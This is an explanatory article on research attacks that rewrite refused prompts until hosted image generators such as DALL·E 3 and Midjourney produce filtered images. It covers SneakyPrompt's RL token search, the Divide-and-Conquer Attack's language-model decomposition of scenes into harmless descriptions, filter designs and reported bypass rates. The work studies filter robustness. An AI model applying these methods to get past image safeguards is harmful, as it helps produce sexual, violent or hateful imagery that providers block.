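# Language models that rewrite prompts to get past the safeguards of commercial image generators

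## How hosted image generators refuse requests, and how a rewriting attack is set up

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Anyone can download some of these models, such as Stable Diffusion, and run them at home. Others, including OpenAI's DALL·E series and Midjourney, are hosted generators, which stay on a company's servers and which users can reach only through its website or programming interface. Every prompt and picture passes through those servers, so the company can refuse requests. Its safety filters (any checks that block a request or an image) are meant to stop sexual and violent material, hateful imagery and, in DALL·E 3's case, pictures of public figures. OpenAI puts its traffic at 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

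Since 2023, researchers have written programs that reword a refused request until the service produces the image. Most of these programs use a language model for the rewording, and the researchers say they want to find out how well the filters hold. Because real examples would be unpleasant to print, some of the papers demonstrate the attack on a filter that forbids cats and dogs, which works the same way as any other filter.

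### The path of a request

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists the safeguards on image requests made through ChatGPT in late 2023. A request would meet them in roughly this order. ChatGPT, which wrote the prompt for the image model, could itself decline the request. A classifier, meaning a program trained to sort inputs into categories, screened the user's messages, and lists of forbidden terms supplemented it. ChatGPT then rewrote any request that passed, adding detail where it was vague, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects generically. DALL·E 3 then generated the image, and another classifier checked it before the user saw it.

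In the last step, if the image classifier classified a picture as racy, the system sent the same prompt back to DALL·E 3 with a special flag that steered the drawing process away from whatever had set off the classifier. A user could therefore get a tamer picture instead of a refusal. This complicates measuring an attack, because an image returned by the service may not contain the forbidden content.

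The provider's rewriting also complicates an attack. Microsoft, which offered DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud, documents that the rewriting always happens, that it varies from run to run, and that the programming interface returns the rewritten prompt along with the picture. An attacker's carefully chosen wording may therefore never reach the image model unchanged, but an Azure customer can see how it was rewritten, which most attackers cannot.

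OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a newer layout, in which the chat model generates images itself, without a separate DALL·E model. Checks still run before and after the image is generated, and current services differ mainly in how much of the checking they hand to language models.

### What a filter reads

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) classifies these filters by their input. Yang and colleagues knew of no earlier published classification, and later papers have adopted theirs.

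A text-based filter checks the prompt before the generator draws anything, so blocking a request takes little computation. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. A subtler one converts the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and blocks the prompt if its vector is close to that of a forbidden phrase. A third option is a classifier trained on acceptable and unacceptable text.

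An image-based filter checks the finished picture, usually with a classifier trained on labelled images. It doesn't examine the prompt, so clever wording helps only by changing the picture. The company has already paid to generate the image by the time the filter checks it, and Deng and Chen (2023), in *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, add that analysing images costs more and takes longer than analysing text.

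A text-image-based filter uses both text and images. The standard example comes with Stable Diffusion and relies on CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that places texts and images in one vector space, so that a photograph of a cat lands near the words "a cat". The filter stores the vectors of 17 unsafe concepts and blocks any picture whose vector is too close to one of them. The label is slightly misleading because the text is this fixed list of concepts. The filter doesn't check the user's prompt, so it behaves much like an image filter against a rewriting attack.

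Text filters later began to use language models as well. Deng and Chen describe the prompt checks of DALL·E 3 and Midjourney as two tests: whether the prompt is safe, and whether it makes sense. The second test, which a word list can't apply, blocks a trick that worked on older filters, where a forbidden word was replaced with a nonsense string that the image model happened to draw as the forbidden thing. Neither company publishes its filter's rules, so this account comes from outside, though OpenAI's own documents agree with its general direction. In April 2026, OpenAI said that "safety classifiers" did the check before generation for Images 2.0. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September of that year, describes policy checks by language models at the same stage. It is hard to say whether the mechanism changed or only the description.

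### What counts as success

Yang and colleagues also supplied the definition that most of this literature starts from. Write M for the generator, F for its safety filter and p for a prompt. F(M, p) = 1 means that the filter blocks the request, and F(M, p) = 0 means that it lets the request through. The target prompt p_t is the original request, the one the service refuses, so F(M, p_t) = 1. A reworded prompt p_a is adversarial relative to p_t if

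- F(M, p_a) = 0, and
- the picture M(p_a) resembles what p_t describes.

If either condition is dropped, the problem becomes trivial. A request for a teapot passes the cat-and-dog filter, but it isn't an attack because it doesn't produce the wanted picture. The words "a cat asleep on a windowsill" describe that picture exactly, but the filter blocks them. A prompt is also adversarial only relative to a particular request that the service has refused.

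There is a practical snag in the resemblance condition. Yang and colleagues compare M(p_a) with M(p_t), the picture that the target prompt would have produced, and the attacker can never see that picture because the service refuses to make it. Their program compares the new image with the text of the target prompt instead. If u is the CLIP vector of the returned image and v the CLIP vector of p_t, then

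CLIP similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The values look disappointingly low to anyone who expects a good match to score near 1. Deng and Chen took 100 harmless prompts that the services accepted, compared each with its own picture and got an average of 0.274. Yang and colleagues switched off Stable Diffusion's filter, let it draw the forbidden target prompts directly, and got 0.298. Their search accepts an image at 0.26. So the whole scale from "tolerable" to "as good as the real thing" covers a few hundredths, and a small difference in CLIP similarity between two attacks deserves some suspicion.

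How much the two conditions conflict depends on the filter. With a word list they hardly conflict, because removing the listed word is enough to get past it. Yang and colleagues recorded the filter's output before and after rewriting, on a scale where anything above 0.5 counts as forbidden. For the word list, the average output fell from 1.000 to 0.000, while the similarity of the pictures to the target prompt was 0.291, close to the 0.298 measured without a filter.

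With Stable Diffusion's own filter, the average fell only from 0.546 to 0.441. That filter blocks pictures that are too close to a forbidden concept in CLIP's space, while the attacker's program rejects pictures that are too far from the target prompt in the same kind of space. A picture therefore succeeds only if it falls in the narrow range between the two thresholds. Yang and colleagues narrowed this range further by raising the similarity that their search required from 0.22 towards 0.30. The search then needed more queries, and the prompts it found failed more often when reused, because pictures closer to the target are also easier for the filter to catch.

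Some papers don't require both conditions when they report a bypass rate, the share of prompts that get past the filter. They count any prompt that passes, so published rates are hard to compare.

### Many wordings, one picture

Deng and Chen say the root cause of successful rewordings is the loose fit between texts and images. People can describe the same scene in many ways, and a prompt filter covers only some of them. For example, a prompt can describe a cat as a small whiskered animal with pointed ears that is washing its paw. Each part of that description is harmless, and a filter that blocked all the parts would also block rabbits, tigers and soft toys.

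While preparing DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that a prompt's wording does not reliably predict whether the image will be safe. Testers could replace forbidden words with harmless ones for things that look the same. OpenAI called these "visual synonyms" and took them as evidence that checking the prompt is not enough by itself. Flagged prompts could also produce safe images, which caused errors in the training data for OpenAI's image classifier because engineers had first labelled images by whether a text filter flagged the prompt. The errors were frequent enough to hurt the classifier, so the team cleaned the labels with a tool that examined the images themselves.

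Yang and colleagues describe prompts as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. The prompts that would produce roughly the wanted picture form a ball around the target prompt. The filter is a boundary through the same space, separating forbidden prompts from permitted ones. If the boundary cuts through the ball, some prompts inside the ball are permitted, and the attacker needs only one of them.

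When Yang and colleagues' program replaces a single word with three tokens (words or fragments of words) from its default vocabulary of 29,127, it can choose from about 25 trillion combinations. Nearly all of them are useless, but the attacker can fail many times and still succeed, while the filter's designer has to get the boundary right everywhere inside the ball.

### The loop

Most of the published systems have the same basic structure. A rewriter, which may be a language model or a smaller program, produces a reworded prompt. The system submits it to the hosted generator, and each submission counts as one online query. If the generator returns an image, a judge decides whether it matches the target prompt. Some form of memory carries the outcome into the next round.

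In the windowsill cat example, the filter might be a word list containing "cat" and "dog". The first candidate moves the scene to a kitchen but keeps the word "cat", so the service refuses it and the search records the failure in its memory. The next candidate mentions only "something soft" on the windowsill. The service accepts it and draws a cushion, which the judge gives a low score. A later candidate describes the animal's ears, whiskers and tail without naming it. The service draws a cat, the score clears the threshold and the search stops. Otherwise, the search would have continued until it used up its query budget, the maximum number of online queries allowed for one target prompt, which Yang and colleagues set at 60.

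If the filter is a classifier that examines the picture, rather than a word list, describing ears and whiskers no longer helps, because the more recognisable the cat is, the more likely the classifier is to catch it. The rewriter has to find a prompt that produces a picture the judge still accepts as a cat but the classifier does not, perhaps because of the angle, the style or the clutter around the animal. Yang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion with a classifier trained to recognise ten kinds of animal. Their program got 99.43% of its prompts past the filter, after an average of about 17 queries each, compared with about two for the word list.

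Systems differ in what they put into each slot. In SneakyPrompt, the memory is a small neural network that learns by trial which replacement words to try. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, keep a written record of earlier successes and failures for a language model to consult. They also add a second judge in front of the generator, which ranks the candidates so that hopeless ones are not sent. Deng and Chen do not use a loop. Their language models write the reworded prompt without contacting the target service, which saves queries but prevents the system from learning from refusals.

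### What the attacker knows, pays and risks

All three papers assume black-box access, meaning that the attacker can see only the service's inputs and outputs, not its model weights, filter rules or intermediate results. A refused request returns a black image or no image, which does not necessarily show which check caused the refusal.

Attackers can run whatever they like on their own machines. Yang and colleagues give their attacker a local CLIP text encoder, which turns words into vectors, as a substitute for the one inside the target. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, every search succeeded, after an average of between nine and ten queries, whether the substitute was identical to the target's encoder or different. Using the identical encoder improved only the fidelity of the images. Keeping the encoder secret therefore seems to give the provider very little protection.

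Services commonly charge for each image, so the papers report the number of online queries as a separate result. Running the rewriter adds a small cost, which Deng and Chen put at about 3.5 cents per adversarial prompt when GPT-4 does the writing.

The attacker also risks losing access, which Dong and colleagues mention as one reason to keep queries few. The price per query is a poor measure of this risk, because a long run of refusals from one account may cost almost nothing and still be conspicuous. In the card, OpenAI states that it suspends accounts in some cases of continuing misuse, but this is in a passage about biological risks, and the company does not say how soon a run of refused image requests would lead to suspension.

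### One-time and re-use attacks

In a one-time attack, the attacker runs a new search for each target prompt and uses the result once. In a re-use attack, the attacker submits a prompt that has already worked, either their own or someone else's. Re-use needs no new search, so many people can use one successful prompt.

Whether a successful prompt keeps working depends mostly on whether the filter checks the text or the image. An unchanged word list or text classifier always returns the same result for the same prompt, and Yang and colleagues measured a 100% bypass rate for re-used prompts against such filters. Image generators start from random noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time, and an image filter blocks some of these pictures. Against the cat-and-dog classifier, the bypass rate fell from 99.43% in one-time attacks to 59.25% on re-use. Language-model filters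 also add a little randomness to text checks. Deng and Chen resubmitted 180 successful prompts to DALL·E 3 ten times each; half passed every time, and none passed fewer than six times.

A re-use rate counts only prompts that have succeeded before, so a higher re-use rate does not mean that re-use is the stronger attack. On OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Yang and colleagues report rates of 57.15% for one-time attacks and 100% for re-use. The 100% rate is slight evidence that the service was filtering prompts rather than images, since an image filter would probably have caught at least a few of the repeats.

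### From hand-written tricks to agents

The first attempts were manual. In 2022 Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered Stable Diffusion's filter and got past it by padding prompts with unrelated text, but this method failed when Yang and colleagues tried it on DALL·E 2. SneakyPrompt automated the search in 2023, but the prompts it found often contained strings that no person would write, which are easy to detect by their perplexity. For a text of N words, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)), where P is the probability that a language model assigns to each word given the words before it. If the model gives every word a one-in-twenty chance, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and gibberish has very high perplexity, so a provider can refuse any prompt above some limit. Researchers responded by using language models to reword the prompts, since their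 output reads like ordinary prose. Deng and Chen split the task among several models with fixed roles, while Dong and colleagues used agents, which are language models equipped with tools and a memory, that revise their approach after each refusal.

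## SneakyPrompt: learning by trial which words to replace

SneakyPrompt was the first published program to run this loop without a person. Yang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and Duke University, released a first version in May 2023 and presented the final paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Its rewriter is an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which is far smaller than a chatbot and uses an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time while keeping a running summary. The program sets the network's weights at random before each search, so the network starts with no information about English and learns only from how the service responds to its guesses.

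Earlier programs for fooling text classifiers, such as TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, swap in synonyms or alter a few letters until the classifier gives the wrong answer. They don't check what an image generator would draw from the altered text, and the best of the three got only 1% of its prompts past DALL·E 2's safeguards. Yang and colleagues wanted a search that got past the filter, preserved the content of the image and used few online queries.

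### Choosing the words to replace

SneakyPrompt leaves most of the target prompt unchanged. It first looks for words that appear on a public list of explicit terms. If it finds none, it uses a text classifier on the attacker's own machine to score the whole prompt, then scores it again with each word removed in turn. It starts with the word whose removal lowers the score most.

The program then replaces each chosen word with m tokens, where m is 3 by default. The candidates come from the vocabulary of CLIP's text encoder, which has 49,408 tokens. Yang and colleagues dropped all tokens longer than ten characters, which left 29,127. If the program replaces n words, it has to fill n × m places, and the number of possible combinations is

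29,127^(n × m).

For a single word this gives the 25 trillion (2.5 × 10¹³) combinations mentioned earlier, and for two words about 6 × 10²⁶.

Limiting tokens to three characters leaves only 625 candidates, while a limit of twenty leaves 48,095. Yang and colleagues tried five limits in this range and found that a larger vocabulary required more queries, but the resulting prompts kept working more often when reused. They suggest that longer tokens dilute the rest of the prompt. The limit hardly affected how closely the images resembled the target.

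### Sampling, scoring and updating

No program can go through 25 trillion combinations one by one, so the network builds a combination in steps. Write C for the full set of replacement tokens c₁, c₂, … The network's probability for C is

P(C) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × P(c₃ | c₁, c₂) × …

The network draws tokens one at a time, each depending on the ones before it, until every place has a token. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions is called a policy, and here the network is the policy.

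The program inserts the tokens into the prompt and sends it to the generator. It then turns the response into a single number, the reward r. For query number q out of a query budget of Q,

- r = the CLIP similarity between the returned image and the target prompt, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, if the prompt passes;
- r = −q / (10Q), if the filter blocks it.

The reward feeds into a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

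loss = −r · ln P(C).

After each query, the program takes one step of gradient descent, nudging all the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. When r is positive, raising P(C) lowers the loss, so the network becomes more likely to draw those tokens again. A negative r has the opposite effect, and the nudge is stronger when r is further from zero.

Yang and colleagues point out in the first version of the paper that the penalty for a refusal grows in equal steps as the search goes on. With a budget of 60 queries, the penalty is 1/600 for a refusal on the first query and 0.1 for one on the last. The network can therefore try strange combinations early on with almost no penalty. Even the largest penalty is less than half the reward for a picture that just meets the required similarity of 0.26. Yang and colleagues don't report trying a divisor other than 10, so it is hard to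 know how much the balance between penalty and reward matters.

### A search on the cat-and-dog filter

Suppose the target prompt is "a cat asleep on a windowsill" and the filter examines each finished picture and blocks cats and dogs. The program replaces only the word "cat", with three tokens. It can make up to 60 queries, and a picture must have a similarity of at least 0.26 to be accepted. After eleven queries, some of them blocked, it has not yet produced a good enough picture.

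At query 12, the three new tokens lead the generator to draw an obvious cat, and the filter blocks it. The reward is −12 / (10 × 60) = −0.02. The loss is now 0.02 · ln P(C), so lowering it lowers P(C), and the network becomes slightly less likely to pick these three tokens again. The picture was a perfect match, but this can't raise the reward because a blocked picture never reaches the attacker.

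At query 13 a different combination passes. The picture shows something furry on a windowsill and scores 0.24. The search continues because the score is below 0.26, but the program still gives the network a reward of 0.24 and saves the prompt as the best so far. The loss is −0.24 · ln P(C), so this update raises P(C), whereas the update after query 12 lowered the probability of the combination tried then. All else being equal, this update is twelve times as strong.

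At query 14 another combination passes and scores 0.27, above the required 0.26. The program makes one last update, which doesn't affect the result, and returns the prompt and its picture. If no query had reached 0.26 before the budget ran out, the program would have returned the prompt from query 13.

By a rough calculation, these nudges could be very small. Suppose the network were only a table with one adjustable score for each token in each place, and all tokens began with equal probability. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used, the combination refused at query 12 would become about 0.6% less likely. The combination that passed at query 13 would become about 7.5% more likely, going from one in 24.7 trillion to one in 23 trillion. A real network shares its weights among all the tokens, so one step can change the probabilities much more, including those of combinations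 it has never drawn. Yang and colleagues don't report how much they changed.

### When the search widens and when it gives up

Sometimes replacing one word isn't enough, because the rest of the sentence still leads to a forbidden picture. If the filter blocks five queries in a row, the program also replaces the next word in its ranking. Yang and colleagues say this raises the bypass rate and reduces the number of queries.

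The program also stops when it would have to replace 30% or more of the prompt. If each word counts as one token, replacing a second word in the six-word windowsill prompt would bring the share to a third, and the search would end with whatever it had saved. A longer prompt allows more replacements. The limit keeps the program from replacing the target prompt with an unrelated one, which would pass easily but produce the wrong image.

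The search also ends when three rewards in a row barely differ, since the network has then stopped making progress. The printed algorithm tests for this by checking whether r(q−2) + r(q) − 2r(q−1) is close to zero. But the penalty grows by 1/600 with each refusal, so this sum is exactly zero after any three refusals in a row. Taken literally, the search would stop there and could never reach the five refusals that are supposed to widen it. In the text of the paper, the rule compares the three rewards themselves, which do differ, and presumably the working program did the same.

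### Comparison with simpler searches

To test whether the network helps, Yang and colleagues compared it with three ways of choosing replacement tokens that involve no learning. They ran the comparison on Stable Diffusion with its built-in filter, using 200 explicit target prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote for them.

Brute force draws every replacement token uniformly at random and tries again if the result fails. Greedy search draws only the first token at random. It then searches the whole vocabulary for the next token that brings the text closest to the target prompt in the text encoder's vector space, adds it, and repeats this until it has filled every place. Beam search does the same with three lists of tokens at once. It extends each list separately with each of its three best next tokens, then keeps the best three of the nine resulting lists.

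In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues calculate how the work each method requires grows with the number of candidates. For one replaced word and 29,127 candidates, brute force must try about 2.5 × 10¹³ combinations, while greedy search makes roughly 87,000 comparisons and beam search about 262,000. In the final version, greedy and beam search make these comparisons on the attacker's machine, where they cost almost nothing. Only the finished prompt goes to the generator and counts as an online query.

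Yang and colleagues also checked whether the attack still produced the intended pictures. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much one collection of pictures differs from another, to compare the attack's pictures with 1,000 that Stable Diffusion drew from the target prompts with its filter switched off. A lower FID means a closer match. For scale, the FID between those 1,000 pictures and more than 40,000 real explicit images was 113, and the FID between 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs and the same real images was 299.

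| Search method | Average online queries | One-time bypass rate | FID | Re-use bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 9.51 | 100.00% | 108.31 | 69.35% |
| Greedy search | 189.38 | 78.21% | 138.25 | 37.14% |
| Beam search | 405.26 | 87.42% | 133.36 | 46.31% |
| Brute force | 1,094.05 | 100.00% | 128.25 | 61.35% |

The network needed about a twentieth as many queries as greedy search and less than a hundredth as many as brute force. Yang and colleagues allowed the simpler searches 5,000 queries per prompt and the network only 60, so a tight limit on the simpler searches doesn't explain the difference. The older text attacks came closer to the network's query count, averaging 28 to 43 queries, but their images were further from the target, with FIDs of 149 to 166.

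Brute force passed more often than greedy and beam search. This may be because greedy and beam search pick words as close as possible to the forbidden description, while Stable Diffusion's filter blocks pictures that are too close to a forbidden concept. After a refusal, these searches also just start again from another random token, without using the refusal to guide the next attempt.

Brute force took about 1,100 random tries on average, so very roughly one random combination in 1,100 both passed the filter and gave an acceptable picture. For a prompt with one replaced word, that would be more than 20 billion working combinations.

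The network's contribution is harder to determine. It begins with random weights, so its first guesses should be no better on average than brute force, and it then has only eight or nine responses to learn from. Yang and colleagues credit the learning and the early stopping together. They don't report a run of random guessing with the same rules for widening and stopping, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. Some of the saving in queries probably comes from learning, because the network's pictures were closer to the target than those of any other method in the comparison. If the saving came mainly from the stopping rules, which let the network accept a picture scoring below 0.26 when brute force would have to continue, its pictures should have been worse.

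### Results on other filters

The average of 9.51 queries was against a weak filter. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter blocked only 63% of the 200 target prompts in their original wording. Yang and colleagues also tested the model with other filters, most of which were harder to bypass. Two classifiers that check the image for sexual content didn't stop any of the searches, but they raised the average number of queries to 17 and 22. Across all six filters they tried on Stable Diffusion, including the word list and the cat-and-dog classifier, the average bypass rate was 96.37% and the average number of queries was 14.68.

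The hardest of the six filters to bypass was a text classifier, which let through 78.84% of the prompts after an average of about 20 queries. Unlike a word list, a classifier evaluates the whole sentence, which can still be suggestive after a word is replaced. The attack could replace at most 30% of the words, which probably made the classifier harder to bypass.

The attacker also had an advantage in both tests of text filters. SneakyPrompt finds the words to replace using the same public list as the word filter, and it ranks words using the same classifier that served as the text classifier. A customer of a hosted generator would not have a copy of its filter, so the average of about two queries against the word list makes the attack look more efficient than it would be for such a customer. Even with this advantage, about a fifth of the prompts failed against the text classifier.

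Yang and colleagues conclude that filters with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) are more robust. The text classifier, with 67 million, was the largest they tried and had the lowest bypass rate. The evidence is thin, because they tested only a few filters, which differed in much besides size. The image classifier with about 216,000 parameters also took more queries to beat than the one with 2.3 million, 22 compared with 17, which is the opposite of what their conclusion predicts.

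### Why a successful prompt can fail the next time

Prompts that had already passed Stable Diffusion's built-in filter passed it again in about 69% of re-uses. Some re-uses fail because each picture is generated from new random noise, and the way the search ends makes these failures more common.

Because the search stops at its first success, a prompt whose pictures pass only seven times out of ten is still recorded as a success. The picture saved with the prompt is therefore better than the prompt's average result. Re-use rates were 70% and 72% for the two classifiers that look for sexual content in pictures, about the same as for the built-in filter.

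Because of the same selection, pictures from re-used prompts also tend to resemble the target less. The search selects a prompt whose picture is close enough to the target, but the next picture from that prompt may be less close. FID rose from 108 in one-time attacks to 149 on re-use with the built-in filter, and from 104 to 135 with the word list, even though every re-used prompt passed the word list. So even with a re-use rate of 100% against a text filter, an attacker may have to submit the prompt several times to get a picture as good as the first.

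All the other methods did worse than SneakyPrompt when their prompts were re-used. TextFooler got 99.20% of its prompts past the built-in filter the first time, but only 29.01% on re-use. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to its small edits and synonyms, which stop working when the random noise changes. Hand-written prompts also had a much lower re-use rate than SneakyPrompt's.

### A cheaper reward

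Most of SneakyPrompt's cost comes from having to ask the generator for a picture before it can give the network any reward. Yang and colleagues built a variant that does most of its learning offline. Let E(p) be the vector that the attacker's own text encoder gives to a prompt p. The alternative reward for an adversarial prompt p_a and a target prompt p_t is

r = 1 − ‖E(p_a) − E(p_t)‖,

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It measures how close the two texts are, and no picture is involved.

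The network repeatedly draws tokens, receives this reward and updates itself on the attacker's machine until it finds a prompt that scores at least 0.60. The program sends a prompt to the generator only once it reaches that score. If the prompt passes the filter, the search ends. If the filter blocks it, the network receives the usual penalty and resumes training offline.

On Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, this cut the average number of online queries from 9.51 to 2.18, while the bypass rate fell only from 100% to 96.42%. Image quality worsened, with FID rising from 108 to 149, and the bypass rate for re-used prompts fell from 69% to 55%. Both losses follow from the design. The program accepts the first picture that gets through without checking its content, and two texts that lie close together in the encoder's space needn't produce similar pictures, especially when one of them contains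 three stray tokens.

The offline version also used a smaller vocabulary. It drew on tokens of at most three characters, which leaves 625 candidates and about 244 million combinations for one replaced word. A smaller vocabulary lowered re-use rates in the other experiments, so part of the drop to 55% may come from the vocabulary rather than the reward.

An attacker who pays for each image and could lose the account may well accept a worse image if it takes two queries instead of ten.

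### DALL·E 2, and what came after

DALL·E 2 was the only hosted generator in the study. OpenAI's filter blocked every target prompt as written. SneakyPrompt got 57.15% of its prompts through, a lower rate than against any of the filters on Stable Diffusion. It took an average of 24.49 queries per prompt, with a standard deviation of about 21.

Every prompt that had bypassed the filter once did so again, but here too the images were less similar to the reference set on re-use, with FID rising from 164 in one-time attacks to 225.

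The conference's reviewers objected that testing one closed filter was not enough to show that the attack works on hosted services in general. Yang and colleagues agreed, but replied that many other services charged too much or had no well-documented programming interface. They had reported their findings to OpenAI and to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Stability AI wanted to work with them on stronger filters, and OpenAI did not respond.

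Nobody can repeat the DALL·E 2 experiment now. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gave May 12, 2026 as the shutdown date for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. An August 2026 Tom's Guide article, *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*, confirms that OpenAI had removed the DALL·E API earlier in the year. The 57.15% figure describes a 2023 filter and does not indicate how today's services would perform. The Stable Diffusion results are easier to check because the model and the filters are public and the whole study ran on two consumer graphics cards.

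However many queries it is allowed, SneakyPrompt's network starts from scratch for every target prompt, so a hundred successful searches for cats don't shorten the next one. It also starts without information about what words mean, and has to find by trial which tokens produce images of animals. A large language model has this information before the first query. Three of SneakyPrompt's five authors have since used a large language model for this task, with Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*.

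## The Divide-and-Conquer Attack: splitting a scene into harmless descriptions

Deng and Chen, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), first posted the Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA) in December 2023. They got the idea from DALL·E 3, where GPT-4 expands a user's short request into a detailed prompt to improve the picture. They reasoned that a language model that can reword prompts to suit an image model can also reword them to get past a filter.

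DACA uses a language model to write the whole adversarial prompt before contacting the hosted generator. If the service refuses the prompt, the attacker can generate another for a few cents and try again.

### Why it writes in full sentences

Deng and Chen designed DACA to write ordinary, coherent English instead of replacing words, because they expected the filters of DALL·E 3 and Midjourney to reject stray tokens as nonsense.

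Evidence for this comes from Midjourney. *SurrogatePrompt* (2023) describes how the company moved from what was probably a list of banned words to automated moderation that takes context into account. Attacks that had worked on DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion failed on Midjourney.

The case for coherent prose is weaker for DALL·E 3. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compares several attacks on DALL·E 3, using ten prompts from each category of forbidden content. SneakyPrompt came second, so DALL·E 3 can't have been rejecting all nonsense at the time. Coherent prose is probably still the safer choice for an attacker, because a provider can easily add a perplexity check at any time.

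### Taking a scene apart

Filters block some images because of a single thing in them, such as a copyrighted cartoon character. They block others, such as a robbery scene, because of what the people or objects are doing to each other, even though each would be acceptable alone. Deng and Chen place most violent, racist and sexual images in the second group and designed DACA mainly around it.

DACA uses a language model in three roles, in a fixed order. The Decomposer lists what the intended image would contain, the Polisher rewords each item to sound harmless, and the Assembler joins the items into one prompt that reads like an ordinary scene description.

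DACA splits a scene with the help of a scene graph, which Deng and Chen call an image ontology. The graph represents a picture as people and objects, their attributes, and the relations between them. An early version of DACA sorted these elements under six headings: the setting, the characters, what they hold, what they wear, what they do, and any remaining details, such as damage to the room.

Given the filter that forbids cats and dogs and the target prompt "a dog chases a cat through a kitchen", the Decomposer would record a kitchen, two animals and one relation, the chase. It would also add details that the picture needs but the prompt leaves out, such as the colour of each animal's coat and a bowl knocked over on the floor.

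The Polisher replaces the animals' names with descriptions of how they look. It also has to disguise the chase, since a filter that checks whole sentences might detect it. It can describe each animal's movement separately, with one leaping towards the worktop and the other running in the same direction with its mouth open. The Assembler then combines the descriptions of the kitchen, the two animals and the bowl into a single paragraph.

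That paragraph never mentions a chase. It replaces the relation between the animals with two separate attributes, and the chase becomes apparent only when someone sees both animals in the picture. A text filter would have to infer the finished scene from the text to detect the problem. A language model can do this to some extent, which may be why the services still refuse many of these prompts.

In an early version of the paper, Deng and Chen also compared the CLIP vectors of the adversarial prompts with those of the target prompts. The two sets were close together, although the services refused the target prompts and accepted many of the adversarial ones. This fits the idea that a filter's boundary can separate prompts with similar meanings.

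A person can write the adversarial prompts by hand. Deng and Chen wrote several pairs of target and adversarial prompts themselves, as examples for the language model to imitate. A person can also read a failed prompt, guess which sentence caused the refusal and change it, which is hardly possible with SneakyPrompt's random tokens.

### How often the prompts passed

Deng and Chen collected 100 target prompts in five categories: violence, gore, crime, discrimination and eroticism. The six language models that rewrote them were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, Spark V3.0, ChatGLM-turbo, Qwen-Max and Qwen-14B. Qwen-14B has 14 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a local server. Together, the models produced 3,600 adversarial prompts for DALL·E 3, or six per target prompt from each model.

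With GPT-4 as the rewriter, 74.8% of the prompts passed DALL·E 3's filter. With Qwen-Max, 76.6% passed, but the difference is about 11 prompts in 600, too few to rank the two models. With Qwen-14B, only 46.8% passed, so the quality of the rewriter matters.

Even the small model's rate is useful to an attacker. If every draft had the same chance of passing, an attacker would need on average about 1.3 submissions for each accepted prompt with GPT-4 and 2.1 with Qwen-14B. The chances actually varied, because DALL·E 3 restricted erotic prompts much more strictly than the rest. The first draft would usually pass for an easy target prompt, while all six might fail for a difficult one.

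An earlier version of the paper gives much higher rates, 95.5% for GPT-4 and 75.5% for Qwen-14B. Half of the categories in that test concerned copyright, where the safeguards were easy to get past. Qwen-14B's prompts succeeded 90% of the time for copyrighted characters and 80% for artists' styles, compared with 67% for discriminatory content and 65% for other inappropriate content.

The copyright categories explain only part of the difference. The two remaining categories average 66% for Qwen-14B, well above the 46.8% in the later test. The new target prompts may have been harder, or OpenAI may have tightened its filter between the tests. The comparison does show that a reported bypass rate depends heavily on which forbidden requests the researchers choose.

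Deng and Chen ran a far smaller test on Midjourney V6, submitting 25 prompts and getting four images for each. The reported bypass rate of 64.0% with GPT-4 as the rewriter is therefore based on 100 images. A text filter checks each prompt only once, so the four images from a prompt are not independent trials. Treating the test as 25 trials gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 80%. That range includes the DALL·E 3 result, so the experiment can't show which service had the stronger filter.

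### What the accepted prompts produced

These bypass rates count every prompt that passed the checks, whatever the picture showed. Because ChatGPT rewrites prompts and DALL·E 3 may redraw racy pictures, an adversarial prompt could pass all the checks and still return a harmless picture, such as two people standing in a street.

Deng and Chen therefore separately measured the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the target prompts. They used the average of 0.274 from their 100 harmless prompts as the standard for a good match. Scores in the re-use test came close to this standard and sometimes exceeded it, while scores for one-time attacks were lower.

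The re-use test, however, included only prompts that had already passed and given good pictures, which favored high bypass rates. Deng and Chen chose 180 such prompts for DALL·E 3 and only five for Midjourney, and submitted each one ten more times. With most rewriters, the average bypass rate on DALL·E 3 was above 80%, and with Qwen-Max it was 98.0%. Re-used erotic prompts also passed much more often than new ones, as one would expect from this selection.

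The similarity scores show that the selected prompts could work more than once. DALL·E 3 drew new pictures each time, and these still matched the target prompts about as well as an ordinary picture matches its own prompt. An attacker willing to sort through some failures can therefore collect prompts that work fairly reliably. The scores are much weaker evidence that three quarters of all of DACA's prompts produce the forbidden picture.

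CLIP similarity is also a poor test of whether a picture is harmful. In the kitchen example, a picture of the two animals asleep at opposite ends of the room would probably still score fairly well, because it contains a dog, a cat and a kitchen. The chase is a small part of the description, but in a violent scene the violent act is the whole reason for the refusal. A useful comparison would be the score of a harmless picture with the same people in the same place.

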